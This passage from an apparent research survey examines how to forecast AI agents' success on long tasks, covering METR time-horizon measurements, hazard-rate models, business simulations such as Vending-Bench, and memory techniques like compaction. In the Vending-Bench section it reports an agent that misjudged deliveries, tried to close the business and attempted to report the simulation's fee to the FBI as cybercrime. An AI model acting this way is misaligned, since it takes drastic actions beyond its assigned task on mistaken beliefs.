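Changing the tasks affected the results more than changing the human times did. Under Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models themselves had not changed. Because horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, or from 109 days to 89 when counting only from 2024.

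METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. So although the November reanalysis is robust to errors in timing the tasks, a forecaster still has to allow for the choice of tasks. A doubling time of 131 days means growth of about sevenfold a year, and 89 days means about seventeenfold. The November figure of 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, falls between the two.

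The new suite has more long tasks, which made the estimates tighter. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes under the old suite, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, and 320 minutes under the new one, with an interval of 170 to 729. The new interval still runs from under three hours to over twelve.

The software that ran the tests had less effect. METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Of five models tested on the old tasks in both systems, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in one system and 119 in the other. This is some reassurance that the results do not depend on a detail of the setup. But METR was comparing two general testing systems and did not vary how much the agents could remember, so the comparison does not show how much agents would gain from better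 memory scaffolding.

Statistical choices affect horizon estimates more as models fail fewer of the benchmark tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the straight line in METR's formula, which assumes that every doubling in human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that tasks that take a person half an hour were, on the whole, not much harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. The straight line works well outside that range.

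So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. A small gain in ability could be enough for most of the first increase.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by predicting results on families of related tasks that they had left out of the fitting. Two versions of their method beat METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were largely from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agree. The finding is therefore mainly a reason to distrust comparisons with models from 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

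They also found that repeated runs contain less information than their number suggests. If METR's fitted probabilities were right and every run were independent, a model's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In the data, this happens 83% of the time. Running an agent a seventh time on the same task would usually produce the same result, so adding tasks improves the precision of a horizon estimate more than adding runs does.

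The straight line may not hold for tasks that take weeks. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability, and if it rises steeply, they could seem to stall while models keep improving. Cotra suspects that very large projects break up into shorter tasks, and if she is right, that would be a reason to expect difficulty to level off. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring such projects by the calendar time a large human team would need.

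The method may not transfer to other kinds of work. In video understanding, METR found little correlation between how long a task takes humans and whether models succeed at it, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study with a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time does not predict success, a horizon in hours has little meaning. Forecasts are uncertain even for software. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable trends that match METR's data about equally well but give sharply different forecasts.

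### Simulated businesses

METR's tasks are self-contained, and an agent can often run a test to see whether its work is right. Running a business is different. Each decision is simple, but a late order in March can leave the shelves empty in April, and the agent must connect the two.

Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, was an early test of sustained work. An agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. A full run could use more than 20 million tokens, but in the main experiments the model received only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. It could save other information in notes and a searchable database.

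The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that collapsed. Typically the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then got sidetracked and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude assumed that goods had arrived before they had, failed to stock the machine and decided to shut the business down. The simulation had no way to close the business, so it kept charging the daily fee, which Claude tried to report to the FBI as a cybercrime.

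Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when an agent broke down and when its context window filled up, and they concluded that memory limits were not the cause. Their result does count against the simple explanation that an agent works well until its window is full and then breaks down.

The lack of a connection between when the window fills and when the agent breaks down does not rule out context loss. Once the window is full, the scaffold keeps dropping old text for the rest of the run, so an agent can lose a delivery date weeks later. If the window filled on day 20, a breakdown on day 90 could still be due to a fact dropped on day 89. Someone would have to check whether the fact was in the prompt when the agent went wrong. The long tangents afterwards look more like looping or self-conditioning, since the agent kept adding to a mistaken story that was still in its context.

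Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year and scores an agent by its final bank balance. Suppliers may try to exploit the agent, deliveries can be late and customers can demand refunds. These problems make the benchmark more like real trade, but they also make the score harder to interpret, because an agent with perfect recall could still lose money by bargaining badly.

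YC-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated startup, controls memory much more directly. The agent has only the last 20 turns in its context, plus a scratchpad for notes. If it learns on turn 30 that a client never pays, it will have lost that fact by turn 51 unless it wrote it down. If the agent later signs that client, an evaluator can read the scratchpad to see whether it failed to record the warning or recorded it and failed to use it.

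Even this tests judgement as well as memory, because an agent deciding what to write down on turn 30 has to guess what will matter on turn 200. The 20-turn limit is also tight by the standards of current agents. YC-Bench is therefore better suited to measuring how well models keep notes than to estimating how often a well-equipped agent forgets.

Other simulations cover similar spans. CEO-Bench lasts 500 simulated days, and the evidence from MerchantBench consists of 48 runs of 365 simulated days each. A simulated day can take one action or fifty, so these figures do not measure the load on an agent's memory. Counting days also overstates the sample size. The MerchantBench runs contain 17,520 simulated days in total, but days within a run depend on one another, so only the runs are separate trials. If half the runs failed, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would be about 36% to 64%.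 Splitting the runs between several models would widen the interval for each model.

Average profit can hide the failures that matter most for long unattended work. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, but one of its runs ended below its starting $500. A forecaster judging whether an agent can keep going for months should look at the share of runs that stay solvent, and when the others collapse, before the average balance. None of these results can be converted into a time horizon, because nobody has established how long a skilled person would need for the same simulated year.

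| Benchmark | What it measures | What it leaves out | Can it isolate memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | Success on checkable tasks, mostly software, by human time | Messy work, prior knowledge of a project, slow feedback | No; longer tasks also demand more skill and planning |
| METR judgement tasks | Quality of work that people must assess | A reliable trend, since the tasks are few | No; they mainly test judgement |
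| Vending-Bench | Consistency over many linked business decisions | Current models; human results beyond one attempt | Only if someone compares the log with the prompt at the breakdown |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Final bank balance after a simulated year | Human working time | Not from the balance, which also depends on bargaining and planning |
| YC-Bench | Running a startup with 20 turns of context and a scratchpad | The larger context windows of current agents | Partly; the scratchpad shows whether the agent recorded a fact |
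| CEO-Bench and MerchantBench | Running a business for 500 and 365 simulated days | Human working time | Not from final results alone; replays with restored facts could help |

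## Choosing a model of how errors accumulate

To estimate an agent's chance of completing a 100-hour campaign from the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported, a forecaster needs an error model, a formula that links the chance of success to task length. Several such formulas fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates for a 100-hour task range from 8% to 26%.

### Independent steps

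The simplest model treats a task as a chain of *n* steps. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to a success level *s* and solving for *n* gives the longest task the agent can complete at that level:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and at 99.9% it has the same chance on a 693-step task. This improvement would add less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but it would raise the chance of completing a 500-step job from 0.7% to 61%.

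When *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that slowing progress on short tests can be an illusion. An agent with 99% accuracy per step doubles its horizon by reaching 99.5%, and again by reaching 99.75%. A chart of its accuracy per step would flatten while its horizon kept growing exponentially.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration. Their experiments contradict the first, because models without thinking made more errors once their context contained earlier ones. The second is false for any agent that runs tests and fixes what fails.

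The formula is still usable if 1 − *p* is the chance of an error that the agent never repairs. If an agent completes a job of 1,000 tool calls half the time, the formula gives one fatal error in about 1,440 calls. The agent's transcript may contain far more mistakes, because most can be harmless.

It is also unclear what counts as a step. One tool call can open a single file or run a script over a thousand files, so the number of steps depends on the scaffold as much as on the task.

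### A constant hazard rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided counting steps by using human working time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute of work the task would take a person. Success then declines with length in the same way that a radioactive sample decays:

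*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *S* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon, which is the agent's half-life in this model. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 70% of eight-hour tasks should complete 49% of 16-hour tasks and 24% of 32-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work.

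Dividing a task into pieces doesn't change its total risk. An hour of work carries the same risk whether it is counted as one 60-minute piece or six 10-minute pieces.

The model also gives horizons at other success levels. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For an agent with a 27-hour half-life, the 80% horizon is almost nine hours, the 90% horizon about four hours, and the 99% horizon about 23 minutes. Horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, so the 99% horizon would have reached any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At November's doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be under two years.

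Ord tested the half-life model on METR's original data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes; the measured figure was 15. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own curves, even though they have one adjustable number instead of two. Ord called this suggestive and asked for a formal comparison. If the model held, it would be indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

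People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would succeed on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting themselves. Ord pointed out that the chart also combines people of different abilities, which would make the curve fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard. Ord added in a footnote that agents' curves could reflect a similar mixture, because some tasks are easier than others of the same length. That possibility became central to the debate a year later.

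### Letting the hazard change

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machines fail and people die. It adds one number, the shape *k*, to the half-life model:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

A shape of 1 gives the constant hazard. The hazard falls as *t* grows if the shape is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of the shape were below 1 for every AI model and mostly close to 0.6. The figure for people was 0.37. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time *t* doubles.

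This changed Ord's mind, and on February 4, 2026, Ord wrote that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Ord was convinced because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have been persuasive, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as one without it.

The table compares three workers with the same 50% horizon.

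| Task length | Shape 1 (constant hazard) | Shape 0.6 (agents) | Shape 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower shape parameter means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, so neither a lower nor a higher value is better overall. As models improved over the years, their hazard fell at all task lengths while the shape hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a shape much like that of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who had expected a more human shape because the model's 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Ord thought the result might be due to noise.

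METR's own curve is the log-logistic, which can be written as

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The slope *b* is METR's *β* divided by ln 2, because METR measures the slope per doubling. According to Ord, the log-logistic fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar for tasks near the horizon but differ greatly for very short or very long ones. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's.

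In March, METR compared about a dozen curves by how well each predicted an agent's results on task families left out of the fitting. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic did about equally well, so this test can't be used to choose between them. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models did best. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information, so forecasters shouldn't give much weight to a single model's slope.

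METR also showed that a few failures on trivial tasks can strongly affect the fitted curve. When analysts altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on very short tasks, so it dropped more steeply at the long end. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

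### How mixed difficulty imitates a falling hazard

METR's curve compares different tasks, not different points in one task. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a comparison can't show a falling hazard, however precise the data.

For a hypothetical agent, half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. Its half-life is 40 hours on the easy tasks and 4 hours on the hard ones, and the hazard is constant within each task.

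| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% |
| 16 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |

The overall 50% horizon is a little over 10 hours. A single half-life of that length would give 7% success at 40 hours, but the agent achieves 25%. Almost all the hard tasks have failed by then, and the remaining successes come from the easy ones. A Weibull curve fitted to the last column would therefore have a shape below 1, which could be mistaken for evidence that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Demographers have long known that a group's death rate can level off with age because its frailest members die first, even if no individual's risk ever falls.

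Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. In a broader model, where tasks differ in difficulty but share a Weibull shape *k*, any *k* of at least *b* can produce a curve with slope *b*. For example, a falling hazard (*k* = 0.8), a constant one (*k* = 1) and a steeply rising one (*k* = 2) can all produce the same curve with a slope of 0.8. Hamilton's fits have the same limit, so a fitted shape of 0.6 means only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and mixed difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than the typical figure for real agents.

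A model's published 50% and 80% horizons show whether its slope is above 1. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the slope is 1 or less, and the curve doesn't determine whether the hazard rises or falls. If it is more than a quarter, only a rising hazard can explain the curve within Zhao's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes is almost exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

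Tasks of the same length clearly differ in difficulty, but nobody has settled by how much. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss gave each task its own difficulty and found that a sizeable share were as hard for models as a typical task 22 times as long. This spread doesn't affect the horizon at 50% success. At 80%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but 48 seconds for tasks drawn at random, because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than very easy ones raise it.

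METR's staff replied that their curve already reflects much of this spread, because they fit it to all the tasks at each length. Moss accepted that it had been wrong to describe METR's figure as applying to a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR also modelled differences in difficulty and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, while Moss's were far below METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because it included tasks whose human times were only estimates. A 20-hour task recorded as taking five hours will look like an unusually hard five-hour task.

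### What repeated runs can show

If each task has its own difficulty for an agent, repeated runs of the same task should agree more often than METR's curve implies. Nguyen and Fithian found that they do, with 83% of sets of runs unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Zhao uses this agreement to recover information about the hazard that a single run per task cannot provide. If the hazard is constant within each task, completing a four-hour task twice carries the same risk as completing one eight-hour task of the same difficulty. An agent should therefore succeed in both of two runs of a four-hour task exactly as often as in a single run of an eight-hour task, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. In the invented example, both rates are 56%.

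If the hazard falls during a task, the second half of an eight-hour run is safer than the first four hours of a new run. Two successful four-hour runs are then less likely than one successful eight-hour run, and as likely as one successful run of some length beyond eight hours. If the hazard rises, this matching length is shorter than eight hours. Zhao measures the distance from four hours to the matching length in doublings. One doubling indicates a constant hazard, more than one a falling hazard, and less than one a rising hazard. Under the Weibull version of the model, the distance is 1/*k* doublings.

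Zhao calculated this distance from METR's public releases of individual runs. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. Zhao counted a model as frontier if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes.

In the older release, the five frontier models had distances between 0.24 and 0.45 doublings, and all five 95% intervals were entirely below one. GPT-5's distance was 0.27, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.48, so its chance of succeeding twice on a four-hour task matched its chance of succeeding once on a task of about 4.8 hours, well short of eight. In the newer release, nine of ten frontier models had intervals below one, all except Claude 4 Opus. None of Zhao's main analyses put any model's interval entirely above one, so the repeated runs don't support the idea that hazards fall during a task. Zhao notes that failing to detect a fall doesn't prove that none exists.

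An analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, supports the same conclusion. It found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, whereas a constant hazard within each task would make it four times shorter.

Runs may also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. A server fault can make several runs launched together fail, which looks like a rising hazard in Zhao's method. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from separate batches. All five frontier models in the older release stayed below one. In the newer release, only five models had enough data, and three of them were below one. A direct test found no sign of extra agreement within batches, but in simulations it detected a modest correlation only 5–13% of the time. Zhao must also assume that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task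 length, which the data cannot confirm.

The evidence is much weaker when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. Three of the five frontier models in the older release then have intervals below one, but none of the ten in the newer release do. When Zhao uses only the tasks with estimated times, none of the six frontier models that Zhao could analyse in the newer release have intervals below one. The newer release therefore shows a rising hazard only when Zhao combines the two groups of tasks.

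Part of this change comes from smaller samples, which give wider intervals, but the estimates also move. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median distance is 0.66 doublings for the full set, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times, although the last figure covers fewer models. Both groups are closer to one than the full set is, so combining them may create some of the apparent rise in hazard. Zhao suggests two possible causes, errors in human times and changes in the mix of tasks, but establishes neither. Purely random errors in the recorded times would tend to hide a rising hazard, so they are unlikely to explain the result in the older release.

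A forecaster should therefore not cite METR's data as evidence that agents become more reliable as a task goes on. There is some evidence that they become less reliable, but it comes from one analysis and is strongest for five models released in 2025.

### Testing the same task at several lengths

Even if the distance were certainly below one doubling, there would be two possible explanations. The hazard might rise during a run because errors compound or the agent loses track of its work. Or long tasks might contain harder material. A 20-hour task might need an insight that no 10-hour task requires, and an agent would then fail more often even if it worked as well in the last hour as in the first. Better memory could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

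METR's public data can't separate these explanations because no task appears at two lengths. Zhao's result implies a rising hazard only if a 10-hour task behaves like the first 10 hours of a longer one. Zhao recommends testing that assumption by cutting tasks at several points and running each length repeatedly.

Suppose a skilled engineer would need 40 hours to port a program, and an evaluator writes tests for the points the engineer would reach after 10, 20 and 40 hours. The agent gets fresh runs for each point and succeeds in 80% of the runs that stop at the 10-hour point. The three shapes then imply different success rates at 20 and 40 hours.

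| Hazard within the task | 10 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (shape 0.6) | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| Constant (shape 1) | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| Rising (shape 2) | 80% | 41% | 3% |

Differences between programs cannot produce this pattern, because every row concerns the same program, but the later files might be harder than the earlier ones. To check, the evaluator could give new agents a correct port of the first 20 hours' work and ask them to finish the rest. If they do as well on the second half as other agents did on the first, a rising hazard must come from the length of the run rather than from harder files. Zhao also suggests inserting errors into the work to help show whether agents repair old mistakes or make more.

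Such a test needs many runs. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to tell any of the three shapes apart at 20 hours. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. A hundred runs of a 40-hour task would be expensive, which is one reason to start with shorter tasks. The running-total and record-keeping experiments vary length within a single task, but their steps are far simpler than those in porting software.

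### Three answers for a 100-hour task

A 100-hour task is 3.70 times as long as the current 50% horizon of 27 hours. These estimates assume that the agent gets one attempt and cannot return to a checkpoint. Under a constant hazard, its chance of success is 2^(−3.70), or 8%. A Weibull curve with shape 0.6 gives 22%, since 3.70^0.6 is 2.19 and 2^(−2.19) is 0.22. A log-logistic curve with slope 0.8 gives 26%, since 3.70^0.8 is 2.85 and 1/(1 + 2.85) is 0.26.

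| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 23 minutes | 8.7 hours | 8% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.4 minutes | 4.1 hours | 22% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 5 minutes | 4.8 hours | 26% |

Zhao uses the slope of 0.8 for illustration. Zhao's fitted slopes for frontier models run from about 0.6 to 1.1, which would give results from 31% down to 19% at 100 hours. The Weibull figure is even more sensitive to its shape parameter. Zhao describes Hamilton's shapes for the leading models as ranging from 0.6 to 0.9, and a shape of 0.9 would lower the figure to 11%.

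Uncertainty about the horizon matters at least as much. ErnestScribbler's error factor implies that the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Across that range, the success rate on a 100-hour task would be 0.3% to 33% under a constant hazard and 15% to 41% under the log-logistic curve. A 100-hour task is also well beyond the range in which anyone has checked these curves. In March, METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

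Repeated runs of the same task often agree, so a success rate like 26% on 100-hour tasks probably means that the agent would nearly always complete some of those tasks and nearly always fail many more.

### Which model to use

For a task drawn at random from the kind METR uses, the log-logistic curve is a reasonable default, with the Weibull as a check. Both curves summarise how success varies across tasks, and Zhao's objection doesn't affect this use. A slope shared across models is safer than one fitted to a single model. Assuming a constant hazard gives a useful pessimistic estimate for tasks beyond the horizon, but actual success could be lower if very long tasks turn out to be harder than the present trend implies.

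The choice of curve matters less for predicting dates. By definition, all three curves give the same date for the 50% horizon reaching 100 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, that would be about seven months after November 2026. The curves give different dates for when agents will complete 80% of 100-hour tasks, but the spread is only about four months. At the same pace, and with the slope and shape unchanged, agents would reach that level 13 months after November 2026 under a constant hazard, 16 months after under the log-logistic curve and 17 months after under the Weibull.

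None of the curves is reliable for success rates of 99% or more. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A forecaster who needs an agent to succeed that often should count its failures on the actual job. If the job consists of many near-identical steps, such as copying records, the independent-steps formula is suitable, as long as the error rate is measured late in a long run as well as at the start.

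If an agent has attempted a job many times, squaring its success rate is the natural starting point for predicting how often it would succeed on a version twice as long. Zhao's estimates for frontier models suggest that this may be too optimistic.

If the first half of a 100-hour task resembles a 50-hour task, the Weibull curve gives a 37% chance that a run will still be on track after 50 hours and a 22% chance that it will finish. A run that is on track at the halfway point therefore has about a 60% chance of finishing. The odds can improve even if the agent has not become more reliable, because getting halfway is evidence that the task is one of the easier ones for that agent.

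To predict whether better memory would make long runs succeed more often, a forecaster needs to know why long runs fail. If agents lose track of their work as they go, starting new sessions with good notes should reduce the hazard late in a run. If long tasks contain harder problems, a new session will face the same problems. METR's success curve could look the same in both cases, so the forecaster needs experiments that keep the task fixed and change only what the agent can remember.

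## Estimating what memory scaffolding adds

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments that hold the model fixed and change only the memory scaffolding. When the whole job would fit in the context window without it, better scaffolding usually cuts costs a lot and raises the success rate a little. The gains are much larger when the agent would otherwise have run out of context and stopped.

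### Eight ways to carry information forward

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The whole record | Nothing until the window is full | Every call processes more tokens | The agent overlooks a fact far back in the record |
| Dropping old tool output | The agent's reasoning and actions | File contents, test logs, search results | Little, if done in large batches | The agent needs an old result that it can't fetch again |
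| Compaction | A summary and the latest turns | Exact wording and minor details | An extra model call each time | A detail left out of the summary turns out to matter |
| Notes and task files | Whatever the agent writes down | Everything else, once it leaves the window | Tokens to write and reread the notes | The agent records the wrong things |
| Retrieval from a store | Everything in the store | Nothing, but the agent sees only what a search returns | Search software and extra calls | The search misses the fact or returns distractions |
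| Folding a finished subtask | The subtask's result | The steps that led to it | A short report per subtask | The agent never closes the subtask, or its report omits something |
| Helper agents | Each helper's report | The helper's own record | A separate context for each helper | A helper lacks background or goes beyond its assignment |
| Fresh session with a handover | Files and a handover document | The rest of the old session | Time and tokens to get started again | The new session misjudges what is finished |

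Most scaffolds combine several of these. Claude Code, for example, uses compaction within a session and notes between sessions.

### Longer windows and old tool output

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, measured how much a longer context window helped Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. They used BrowseComp-Plus, in which agents search a collection of documents for obscure facts, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software. Increasing the window from 32,000 to 327,000 tokens raised the success rate from 28.6% to 47.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 43.6% to 55.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

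Much of a long record is material the agent has finished with. In *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, an agent read eight research reviews of about 41,000 tokens each. The text of the reviews made up 96% of the final record of 335,279 tokens. A scaffold can replace such text with a short placeholder but keep the tool call, which shows what the agent read and lets it read the text again. In a smaller demonstration, replacing two of three documents this way cut the record from about 129,000 tokens to 43,000.

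In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do worse without old tool output. On SWE-bench Verified, they compared agents that kept the full record, agents whose scaffold dropped tool output more than ten turns old, and agents whose scaffold summarised older turns. These are the success rates and costs per task for three of their five model set-ups.

| Model | Full record | Old output dropped | Older turns summarised |
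|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

The first two rows show a large saving and no clear change in success, given that each success rate has a margin of error of about four points. In the third row, both methods made the agent significantly worse, so old output is sometimes useful.

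Summarising usually saved less money than dropping output, partly because agents with summaries kept going longer. Gemini without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with old output dropped. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries also made up as much as 7% of the total cost. In a trial on 50 tasks, a hybrid that dropped old output first and summarised only much later was 7% cheaper than dropping alone and 11% cheaper than summarising alone.

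The best window length depends on the scaffold. When Lindenbauer and colleagues applied the ten-turn rule to the OpenHands scaffold, performance fell drastically. It recovered only after they tuned the number of turns, testing windows of up to 58. OpenHands keeps failed attempts that the first scaffold deletes, so ten turns contain less useful history. A comparison that skips this tuning can make a rival method look better than it is.

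### How compaction works and what it loses

Dropping tool output slows the growth of the record but doesn't stop it, because the agent's own reasoning keeps accumulating. Compaction keeps the record below a fixed size. A typical version has six steps:

1. Choose a token threshold and a number of recent turns to protect.
2. Before each model call, count the tokens in the record. If the total is below the threshold, send the record unchanged.
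3. Otherwise, set aside the original instructions, the task and the protected turns.
4. Ask a model to summarise everything else, including decisions, findings, failed attempts, changed files and the next step.
5. Check that the summary is complete and fits the space available, since the agent will no longer see anything it leaves out.
6. Build a new record from the instructions, the task, the summary and the protected turns, and let the agent continue.

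Each compaction summarises the previous summary along with the newer text. If a fact had a 95% chance of surviving each round, it would have only a 60% chance of surviving ten. In practice, some facts are more likely to survive than others. A check of one summary of about 2,800 tokens looked for six details and found all three that were central to the task but none of the three from appendix tables. The check searched for short strings such as "18", so some matches could have been chance. Still, the pattern is expected, and it is a problem for any agent whose later work depends on a detail that seemed minor when the summary was written.

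Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, shorten or delete old context instead of summarizing it. Their scaffold keeps the instructions and latest turns in full, cuts older reasoning to 300 characters a turn, shortens old tool calls and drops any old result longer than 500 characters. It also discards whatever the previous compaction left, so an early fact survives only if the agent has restated it since. They argue that a mostly correct summary is risky because the agent assumes it has everything it needs and doesn't go back to the files.

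The tests used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, CliffCompaction scored 61.4% at $0.19 per task, compared with 55.5% at $0.26 for summaries. Keeping the full record scored 59.2% at $0.40. On SWE-bench Verified, where runs are shorter, four methods scored within 2.6 points of one another.

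On SWE-bench Verified, a sliding window, which drops the oldest turns, made agents 7–9% more expensive than keeping every turn. It should have been the cheapest method because it needs no extra model call, but it changes the early part of the prompt so often that the server can't reuse its earlier work, and fresh input costs five to six times as much as reused input.

Compaction made the largest difference on KernelBench, where agents rewrite programs for graphics chips to make them faster and can keep improving them as long as they have room. Without compaction, 98% of the runs with Kimi K2.7 filled the model's 256,000-token window before their 200-step limit, typically after 99 steps. Their programs ran on average 1.30 times as fast as the originals. With CliffCompaction, the average speedup was 2.23 times after 200 steps and 3.58 times after 400. Some of that gain reflects more work, but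 at equal cost CliffCompaction still reached 2.02 times, compared with 1.30 without compaction. Ordinary summaries reached 3.47 times after 400 steps at almost the same cost as CliffCompaction, so using either form of compaction mattered far more than the choice between them.

### Training an agent to compact

Compacting a record at a token threshold may interrupt a difficult step. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to choose when to compact, for example between finding a bug's cause and fixing it. The untrained model rarely did so, even with rules in its prompt. During data collection, a stronger model corrected Qwen's decisions about when to compact, what to keep and what to do next. The researchers trained Qwen on the corrected runs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks.

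Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% with the full record to 39.6%. In the same comparison, compaction at a fixed length gave 28.8% without training and 32.7% with *CompactionRL*, a method that trains agents with such compaction.

With a generous budget, only a small part of the 9.2-point gain came from compacting the agent's record. Most of it came from training that made the model a better programmer. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by running the trained model again with a scaffold that ignored its requests to compact. Compaction was worth 1.9 points with a budget of $4.00 per task. With $0.10 per task, it was worth 19.9 points, because the agent got further before the budget ran out.

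*CompactionRL* (2026) notes that earlier projects often trained only part of the system, such as the component that manages the context, and left the agent unchanged. Gains from such projects are easier to attribute to memory. *REMORY* (2026) adds a learned neural memory to the written summary. It tests two recent open models, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, with and without this memory and reports consistent gains.

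### Notes the agent writes for itself

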